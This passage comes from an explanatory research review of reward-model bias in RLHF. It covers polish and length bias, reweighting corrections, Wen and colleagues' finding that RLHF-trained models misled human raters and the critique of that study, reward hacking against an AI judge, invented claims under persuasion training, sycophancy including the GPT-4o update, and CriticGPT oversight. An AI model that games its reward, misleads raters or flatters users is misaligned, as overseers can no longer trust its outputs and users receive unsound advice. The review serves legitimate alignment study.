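| Rater who infers quality from polish | Normal distributions, independent errors, a rater who combines the evidence correctly | The rater sees quality exactly, or believes polish is unrelated to it |
| Reward model with a noisy measure of quality | The same distributions, and errors unrelated to polish | The reward model measures quality exactly, or polish is unrelated to it |
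| Policy with costs | Quadratic costs, no displacement, reward weights that stay fixed | The reward gives polish no weight |
| Holmstrom and Milgrom | A worker who responds to pay and an employer who knows what the measure misses | The employer can measure every task accurately, and the worker doesn't mind risk |
| Lang and colleagues | Unlimited comparisons, and a rater who correctly averages over beliefs that may be wrong | The rater sees everything, or knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly |

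The assumption that reward weights stay fixed is questionable, because developers can collect new ratings as the policy changes. Suppose raters noticed that the correlation between polish and quality had fallen to 0.25 and adjusted their estimates correctly. At a reliability of 0.3, the weight on a point of polish would drop from 0.38 to 0.09, and the policy's best response would favour polish by about 1.2 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. Fresh ratings could therefore undo most of the shift toward polish, but only if raters discover that polish has become a weaker sign of quality, which they would have to learn from plans whose quality they can barely judge.

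## What do reward models respond to, and can a surface bias be removed?

In theory, a reward model that measures quality poorly should rely on polish instead. The earliest evidence that real reward models do this concerned length and is now several model generations old. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues examined public preference datasets and reward models trained on such data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet recount in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) that the longer answer had won 56% to 63% of the comparisons, depending on the dataset. The reward models learned a strong correlation between length and score from this mild imbalance.

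A reward model can exaggerate a preference because its scores always put one answer first. Suppose length is the only thing it can detect, and raters chose the longer answer 60% of the time. The reward model will then score the longer answer slightly higher in every pair. Training can amplify that small difference, as in the hospital example.

These early results couldn't show how much of the preference was a mistake, because longer answers may also have been better. To find out, researchers have to vary the style of an answer while keeping its substance fixed.

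### When the wrong answer looks better

RM-Bench, which Yantao Liu and colleagues published in 2025, does this for 1,327 prompts in chat, programming, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a right answer and a wrong one. In chat, the wrong answer contains deliberately inserted factual errors. In programming and mathematics, automatic checks establish which answer is correct. The original answers are detailed and use Markdown, a way of marking headings and lists. A language model rewrote each in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and the other short.

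Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The right answer is more elaborate in three, the styles match in three, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the other three, which are called style-adversarial pairs. A reward model that responds only to substance should do equally well on all nine.

Wang and colleagues reproduce published scores for 17 reward models, including the six below. The last two columns convert the accuracies into standard deviations on a normal curve to roughly estimate how much substance and style drive each model's choices. The substance figure comes from accuracy on matched pairs, and the style figure is half the distance between the easy and adversarial scores.

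| Reward model | Right answer more elaborate | Styles matched | Wrong answer more elaborate | Substance | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| InternLM2-20B | 79.4% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 1.07 | 0.44 |
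| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 1.87 | 0.23 |

The first two models pick the right answer less than half the time when the wrong one is more elaborate, because style affects their scores more than substance does. The best model in the newer Skywork-V2 series picks the right answer in 93.5% of the same pairs.

Within that series, the models that recognise substance better also rely less on style, as the errors-in-variables argument predicts. But the models also differ in size, in the language model they started from and, for the last one, in training data, so the pattern doesn't establish the cause. InternLM2 is an exception, because it is little better than the first two models at recognising substance, but style affects it about as little as it affects the best Skywork model. A reward model can therefore be poor at recognising substance without relying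 heavily on style, although the two problems often occur together.

### Judges that can work out the answer

Developers also use language models as judges, and the best of these now barely respond to style on this test. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 on 500 RM-Bench prompts, showing it every pair in both orders. It chose the right answer in 91.8% of matched pairs and 90.1% of style-adversarial ones. Between the same two sets, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.6% for JEV, a much cheaper commercial judge that returns a verdict without writing out its reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model built on Qwen3 scored 70.6% on the adversarial pairs, close to its published result.

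Other comparisons by Li and colleagues suggest why GPT-6 held up. JEV scored within about two points of GPT-6 on judgments that can be made directly from the text, such as whether a supplied document supports a claim. It trailed by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles, where the judge had to derive or check a result. On the style-adversarial pairs, it trailed by 9 points in chat but by 23 in mathematics. Style seems to mislead a judge most when the judge can't work out the answer itself.

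JEV's errors don't come from a simple preference for length. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult problems with objectively correct answers, JEV trailed GPT-6 by 14.6 points. But when the two answers clearly differed in length, JEV chose the longer one 46% of the time, and the longer one was right 50% of the time.

Misleading style also made JEV's confidence a less reliable sign that it was right. When JEV gave its verdict a probability of at least 0.9, it was wrong 1.5% of the time if style favoured the right answer and 7.9% of the time if style favoured the wrong one. People who answer an easier question than the one asked often feel similarly confident.

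These results are good evidence that an automatic grader can resist polish, but RM-Bench mostly uses problems whose answers a capable model like GPT-6 can check, such as calculations. Nobody can work out from a hospital's plan whether the staff will follow it. Li and colleagues also tested judges on 200 general responses that people had labelled for invented claims, with no source document to check against. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 matched the labels 53.5%, 54.0% and 56.0% of the time, barely better than chance, yet gave their verdicts average probabilities of 0.91 to 0.96. Li and colleagues did not test GPT-6 on these responses, so a stronger judge might do better.

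### Where people disagree

If unreliable human judgment weakens the training signal, reward models should match people less well on answers that people disagree about. Most datasets have too few ratings per answer to test this. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 AI responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and for each of 500 pairs of responses. It then compared these ratings with scores from six highly ranked reward models and four AI judges.

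The models' scores correlated less well with average human ratings where raters disagreed most and among answers that people considered similar in quality. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models may score one answer much higher than another when people on average like both equally, and that training then pushes the policy toward the higher-scoring answer without good reason.

Part of the drop would occur even if the models were equally accurate on all answers. On a five-point scale, an answer whose raters split evenly across all five scores averages exactly 3, so the most disputed answers tend to have similar averages, and this narrower range lowers the correlation. If a model's scores correlate at 0.60 with human ratings, selecting answers so that the ratings have half their original spread reduces the correlation to about 0.35, even though the size of the model's errors hasn't changed.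 Jiang and colleagues got similar results when they chose the subsets in other ways, but those methods don't remove this problem. The researchers also didn't test whether the models relied more on surface features when people disagreed.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) found the same pattern with AI judges. Its dataset, UPHELD, contains conversations written by professional scriptwriters and AI-written alternatives to each turn. Five people rated each alternative on how similar it was to the original in content and style, and on whether it was a reasonable reply. An AI judge that answered yes or no matched the winning human label 75.5% of the time when two of the five raters had chosen it, 80% when three or four had, and 93% when all five had. For a judge that used a five-point scale, the figures were 34%, 38% and 63%.

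If a label wins with two votes out of five, other raters could easily have picked a different one, so even an excellent judge would match it less often. Subasic and colleagues reasonably treat disagreement as a sign that an item is hard, but the figures combine how hard the item is for the judge with how unreliable the label is.

An older experiment is more informative because it changed the training data. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained four reward models on comparisons of summaries from OpenAI's dataset. They trained each model on 2,000 comparisons, chosen by how much the raters had agreed. They then measured how well the models' scores tracked expert ratings of other summaries.

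| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The correlations with fluency and factual consistency are both about 60% lower in the first row than in the second, which fits the idea that random disagreement weakens the whole signal. If disagreement by itself pushed a reward model toward surface features, only the correlation with factual consistency should have fallen sharply. The correlation with relevance, which requires deciding what matters in the source, is more than 80% lower, so the table also gives some support for a shift away from harder judgments. Each selection has only one reward model, so small differences in the table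 may be due to chance.

The model trained on comparisons from the full range of agreement levels was best at predicting votes on unseen comparisons. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that raters agree most when one summary is obviously better, and that a reward model learns only superficial lessons from such pairs. Discarding disputed comparisons, as Nvidia did with about a tenth of the samples in its dataset, may therefore remove useful information. But keeping them also has a drawback, because the same model was much worse at tracking factual consistency than the one trained on high-agreement pairs.

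Reward models can sometimes predict preferences that depend on the individual. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers, in which one answer addressed what a particular user cared about and the other was written to ignore it. Most of the reward models and AI judges tested chose the better-fitting answer 60% to 75% of the time without any information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers, scored highest at 75.94%.

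Ma and colleagues report that stylistic shortcuts don't explain these results, which counts against the view that reward models respond to little beyond surface features. They suggest instead that one person's wishes often overlap with what most people want. General quality may also have helped, since human evaluators rated the chosen answers about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones about 4.4. The test has no comparison group of less personal questions, so it can't show whether disagreement makes a reward model's task harder.

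### Changing the weight of each training example

Wang and colleagues tried to remove style bias from a reward model without collecting new ratings. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 74,508 preference pairs, then sampled many slightly altered versions of it. If the versions that fitted a training pair well tended to do badly on style-adversarial questions, giving that pair more weight would probably make the bias worse.

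They made this estimate for every training pair and calculated weights to make the model do worse on easy pairs and better on matched and adversarial ones. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then retrained the model. The first three rows below average five training runs, and the last comes from a single run in which the weights depended only on length.

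| Training weights | Right answer more elaborate | Styles matched | Wrong answer more elaborate | Substance | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Aimed at three groups of pairs | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Aimed at fifteen groups of pairs | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Based on length alone | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 0.43 | −0.34 |

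The first set of weights cut the influence of style by about two-thirds. By this measure, the retrained model relies on style as little as the best Skywork-V2 model. But it is far worse at recognising substance, and the new weights didn't improve that. It gained 14.2 points on adversarial pairs but lost 14.0 on easy ones because it could no longer use style to get them right.

Retraining barely changed the results on code. The original model could hardly tell right from wrong code, scoring 52.2% on matched pairs, and the retrained model scored 52.9%. On adversarial pairs, where the wrong answer was more elaborate, accuracy went from 29.1% to 29.4%, so the model still chose the wrong answer about 70% of the time. In chat, where the original model had scored 73.2% on matched pairs, retraining removed the bias almost completely. Reducing the reward for style may be hardest where the reward model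 has little else to base its scores on, though the mathematics results show that some improvement is possible even when its judgment is weak.

Weights based on length alone overcorrected, so the model scored plainer answers higher. They also reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, by 9.4 points, compared with 1.4 for the first set of weights and 4.3 for the more detailed set.

The first set of weights caused an unexpected failure on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response is to answer rather than refuse. When the helpful answer was also the more elaborate one, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced this largely to 2,112 training pairs in which raters had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. The correction had reduced the weight of those pairs because the preferred answer was longer,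 even though in these pairs the longer answer was also better. Restoring their normal weight removed about two-thirds of the drop, and the model kept its gains on adversarial pairs.

Wang and colleagues took the target for these weights from RM-Bench, which was also their main test of the weights. More importantly, they didn't train a policy with the corrected reward model. They suggest this as a possible next step, and *Reward Bias Substitution* explains why this step matters.

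### A shorter answer and a more confident one

Lamparth and colleagues gave a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, a simple incentive to write less. They trained it with a Skywork-V2 reward model that gets 86.5% of style-adversarial pairs right, and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process. The parameter λ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers ran the training four times at each of three settings.

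| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty had not changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have considered the correction a success.

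Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where removing one bias redirects training toward another. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedging takes words. Human raters might not notice the loss of hedging either, since crowd workers in the Hosking study marked the fewest errors in assertive answers.

Accuracy may instead have fallen because shorter responses leave less room to recall facts or work through a question before answering. This could happen even if nothing had rewarded confidence. The experiment shows that the penalty did harm that developers might miss, but it doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

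Penalising length could favour flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit users' accounts of personal conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the question. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment's tests.

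### Why fixed answers can't reveal a relocated bias

Many corrections start with a fixed set of answers. The developer estimates how much the reward model's scores depend on length in that set, subtracts that amount, and checks that the dependence is gone. The check will succeed because it uses the same answers the correction was calculated from. But the policy then learns from answers it writes itself, where length may correlate with different features.

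As a simplified example, suppose length and confidence are normally distributed in the starting policy's answers, the reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of either, and β is 1. Training then raises the average of each feature by its covariance with the total reward. If length and confidence are unrelated, both rise by one standard deviation. If length is then removed from the reward, length stops rising and confidence still rises by the same amount.

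Now suppose the policy's longer answers tend to contain more hedging, so that length and confidence correlate at −0.5. Rewarding both pulls the policy in partly opposite directions, so each rises by only 0.5. If the developer removes length from the reward, confidence rises by 1 and the answers become shorter than they were before training. Confidence rises twice as much, even though its own reward is unchanged, because the reward for length no longer counteracts it.

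Removing the reward for length lowers quality if this policy's longer answers tended to be better, and raises it if they tended to be worse. The same correction can therefore have four results, depending on the policy:

| In the starting policy's answers | Length unrelated to confidence | Length related to confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers tend to be worse | Successful correction | Quality improves, but confidence also changes |
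| Longer answers tend to be better | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

A test on the developer's fixed answers gives the same result in all four cases, because those answers don't depend on the policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove this in general by constructing four starting policies that lead to the four outcomes with the same reward model, correction and test data. No score calculated from the test data can distinguish the four cases, however large or varied the set of fixed answers is, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

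They also retested two published corrections on five reward models. For each question, a policy wrote several answers and the reward model chose the one with the highest score. One correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when all answers were pooled. But the reward model chooses among answers to the same question, and in that comparison the four newer reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, this bias was stronger than the original one. On a general test of quality, the chosen answers got worse for two of the reward models and better for two others, while accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points for one.

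Fixed tests are also a weak guide to training results. Ma and colleagues designed their benchmark to predict how useful a reward model would be, then trained the same small policy with each of six reward models. The benchmark ranking correlated at only 0.37 with the ranking of the trained policies, though that figure is very uncertain with only six models.

### Measuring the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published papers on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none gave enough evidence to show that a correction had worked without shifting the bias elsewhere. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of those the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method. Another twelve reported a measured improvement in the trained policy's own outputs but didn't check a stated list of other biases for changes. The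 remaining thirteen didn't measure the change in quality on the policy's outputs. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence.

Many of these corrections may still have worked. A method that made answers shorter may also have made them better, but nobody can confirm this without the missing measurements. Of the two corrections that Lamparth and colleagues retested, one improved quality for four of the five reward models.

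Lamparth and colleagues recommend comparing what the policy writes with and without the correction. Developers can use the reward model to choose among several answers from the policy, or run a short round of training. They should then measure quality along with length, confidence and sycophancy. The same correction can succeed with one policy and fail with another, so the researchers recommend testing at least two policies from different model families. They also ask developers to report how much the correction changed the overall spread of the scores, because shrinking every score makes a policy change less, which can look as if the bias has been removed.

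They prove that these measurements are enough to distinguish the four outcomes if the list of features includes the ones that matter. A bias toward something nobody measured, such as a reassuring table of risks, could still grow unnoticed. Averages can also hide changes, such as when a policy becomes more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones.

The remedy depends most on a trustworthy measure of quality. Lamparth and colleagues could check responses against known answers to factual questions, which is how they discovered that the shorter responses were less accurate. A developer training a model to write hospital plans could measure how long the plans are and how confident they sound. But to tell a successful correction from an overcorrection, someone would still have to judge whether the plans had improved.

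## Does training on human ratings make models more convincing without making them better?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human ratings makes a model's mistakes harder to notice. They showed people outputs from before and after training, on tasks with known answers. People approved more of the outputs produced after training, but hardly any more of those outputs were correct. Three researchers who later set out to build on the experiment found serious faults in it, and they doubt that we can learn much from it about RLHF as developers normally practise it.

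### More approval without more right answers

In the reading comprehension task, the model received a passage, typically around 5,000 tokens long, and a question with two possible answers. It had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers hired 35 raters through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests, which numbered 34 on average.

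Wen and colleagues used three rewards to train the models, which had about seven billion parameters. For reading, one reward model learned from people's judgments of arguments about similar questions. Another learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how raters check programs. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest official tests and 0 if it didn't. It correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

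| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, false positives (wrong outputs that raters approved) rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These figures are percentage points. In relative terms, raters approved wrong outputs about 60% more often than before. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 in each row, so each percentage could be off by about ten points. Rises this large are still unlikely to be due to chance. After training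 with the first reward model, raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

Reduced effort by the raters doesn't explain the change. On reading-comprehension questions, they used the full three minutes whether they were judging the model before or after training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correct answers only. More of the outputs were correct after this training, and false positives rose much less.

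The raters' written comments suggest how the trained models misled them. Both the original and the trained reading models invented quotations, but the original's were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's seemed to support its answer. The original sometimes argued for one answer and then chose the other, which raters noticed. The trained model's arguments were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters relied on their own simple tests, which the faulty code often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test.

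Raters can easily see a quotation, but they have to search a long passage to check whether it appears there. The hypothesis predicts this kind of change.

### A reward model that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found that, during training, both reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story. An argument that Anna sold the farm, supported by a quotation, would get the same score whether Anna or her brother sold it in the story. The reward models could reward an argument for sounding right, but they couldn't check it against the story.

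During training, the model saw only the beginning of each story because the code cut the input to 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question. It classified 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories as insufficient. A model that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the rest would be right only about 56% of the time. Partial clues could raise that a little, and in Wen's control, rewarding correct answers brought some improvement. But the experiment's setup largely prevented the model from getting better at reading.

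The starting model supplied with the code chose answer B 88.5% of the time, which was another sign of trouble. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter in about 98% of its answers.

In a revised version of the experiment, the reward model and the model in training both received the full story. Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, replaced Llama 2, and the model was told to reason before answering instead of afterwards. New instructions also told both models that a quotation would count as verified only if it matched the story word for word. With a general reward model, as before, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. The reward rose along with accuracy, so worse performance no longer led to higher reward.

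Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing and shortened stories, but another of their runs contradicts this. In that run, they kept the new model and instructions but again hid the story from the reward model and gave the model in training a shortened version. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story did matter for learning to answer correctly. But they define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and that no longer happened. The new model or the new instructions must have prevented it, and the team didn't test those two changes separately.

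The rerun by Chandna and colleagues covers one of the three settings and includes no human raters. It shows that the same general method can make a model much more accurate when the model has the evidence, but not whether the remaining wrong answers, more than a quarter of all answers, had become easier or harder for people to detect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead people, but dispute Wen's evidence and the likely size of the effect.

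### What the original researchers replied

In a response printed with an earlier version of the critique, Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately used flawed reward models to study what happens when supervision is flawed. They said they hadn't prompted the models to deceive anyone, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. They had hidden the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They also said that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies, unlike the leading laboratories, might lack the computing power to avoid this.

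The point about time has some merit. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, and the raters had three. Even before the model was trained, their verdicts on the reading task were wrong more than 40% of the time, so having the passage evidently didn't let them check much. But the raters could at least search the passage for a suspicious quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. Chandna and colleagues add that in the earlier research Wen's team cited as a precedent, judges without the full text had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. They also object that Wen's team never mentioned the missing or shortened stories in the paper.

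Shortening the stories for the model in training is harder to defend as an imitation of weak supervision, because a hurried rater may reward the wrong answer but doesn't prevent the model from reading the full story. The reading results therefore show what happens when both the model's answers and its rewards are produced without most of the evidence. In those conditions, real people did find the trained model's wrong answers more convincing, and the critique doesn't overturn that measurement.

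The programming result is less vulnerable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. But the reward came from running the program, so it depended partly on whether the program worked. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the faults they found explained most of the effect here. A different limitation is that a fixed rule stood in for the reward model. The experiment shows what can happen when a model trains against a check as shallow as the raters' own, but it doesn't test what a reward model would learn from the raters' verdicts.

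### Seeing the evidence and being able to check it

A judge who bases rewards only on a model's argument can't favour the truth over an equally plausible falsehood. Giving the judge the evidence helps only if the judge can use it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this at Google DeepMind with an AI judge in place of human raters. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, rewarding solutions that a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged correct. The judge saw the problem and the whole written solution. Accuracy on unseen problems rose to about 73%, then declined while the reward kept rising, so a developer without known answers wouldn't have seen when to stop training. The judge also became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A reward based on the known answers raised accuracy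 to about 77%.

Rewarding persuasion directly has a more extreme effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained only to change a simulated listener's beliefs. Against a stubborn listener, invented claims on one test rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. RLHF doesn't normally reward a model for changing anyone's mind, but a reward that doesn't distinguish true claims from invented ones won't discourage a model from inventing claims.

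*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar combination after RLHF. More than 80% of responses received a perfect satisfaction score, but the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements. However, satisfaction scores don't measure how often people believed something false, which Wen's team did measure.

### Do people reward a model for agreeing?

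Sycophancy is an example of a model pleasing people at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset Anthropic collected from crowd workers. GPT-4 labelled each pair of responses on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. No single feature changed the chance of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

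They also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and compared corrections with persuasive answers that agreed with the user. Claude 2's reward model scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions agreement still won 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to spot. These workers had no personal stake in the misconceptions, so their mistakes reflect difficulty in telling good arguments from bad ones more than a wish to hear agreement.

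Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But picking the highest-scoring of several answers from an earlier model reduced two kinds, including one that had increased during reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't have been its only source.

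*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong, which the 2023 analysis didn't do. It covered three datasets and used an AI grader that matched human labels about 92% of the time. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

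| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the raters' preference for agreement appears in cases where agreeing is correct, which weakens the idea that they simply like flattery. The datasets differ most in the last row. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions. HH-RLHF's crowd workers were instructed to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. To study differences in values, Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries.

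The datasets also contain different questions and answers from different models, so we can't conclude from them that people want agreement more when the question is their own. Across all claims, the crowd workers favoured agreement slightly more than the Chatbot Arena users did. Some of the narrower categories may also be small, and with only 100 comparisons, a gap could easily be off by 15 points.

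### Thumbs-up clicks and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

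The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It didn't say what that signal consisted of, so we can't conclude that paid raters' judgments had been the safeguard. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the click-based reward. Memory of past conversations may also have contributed to the sycophancy in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training.

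OpenAI's checks before the release relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Results from automatic tests also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

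Chandna and colleagues stress the difference between user feedback and annotators' judgments. They accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in real products, but doubt that Wen's experiment shows how strongly ordinary training on annotators' ratings misleads them. A developer can give annotators written instructions, pay them for accuracy and dismiss the careless ones. Users choose whether to give feedback, usually on answers to their own problems, and nobody has asked them to check those answers.

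Users also have an advantage over paid raters, who have to guess what a question meant. A thumbs-down can show a developer that an answer missed the point, and OpenAI says it usually does mean something went wrong. User feedback may be better evidence about what users intended and worse evidence about whether the advice they like is sound. Wen's reading experiment can't settle which source is safer. Paid raters approved more wrong answers after the model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and the increase was almost the same after it was trained on judgments of similar arguments, but neither reward model could see the story.

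### Do people learn to distrust a convincing adviser?

Users might eventually correct a misleading model by noticing that its advice fails. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four preregistered experiments. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. For the early conversations, the researchers told some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

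When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went on to follow the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, though Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Participants had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against, because the questions were hard. An earlier group, choosing between two options, had answered only 47% correctly.

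These models argued as instructed, so the experiments don't show that training on ratings makes a model misleading. Nobody appears to have repeated Wen's comparison of the same model before and after training with human raters and full access to the evidence. But Jones's results suggest that users' clicks won't correct a misleading model unless they learn how its advice turned out. A hospital manager who likes Plan A will probably click thumbs-up on the day it arrives, long before the Friday switch-off.

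## Do AI assistance and decomposition help raters judge substance?

Scalable oversight methods aim to let people supervise AI on tasks they can't reliably judge unaided. Some give the rater an AI assistant that points out faults. Others use decomposition, which splits a task or judgment into parts that are easier to check.

### Planting a bug to make the question checkable

OpenAI tried the first approach on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique ChatGPT's code. RLHF required people to rate the critiques, which is no easier than rating the code. A critique can sound expert while describing a bug that doesn't exist, and a rater who has missed a serious bug can't tell that the critique has missed it too.

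To solve this, the team had contractors insert a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT, then describe it as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors could consult an AI critic while they worked and were told to choose bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. Raters then saw the description of the bug beside four critiques and scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it pointed out that bug, whether it missed any severe problem, whether it contained trivial or invented problems, and how good it was overall.

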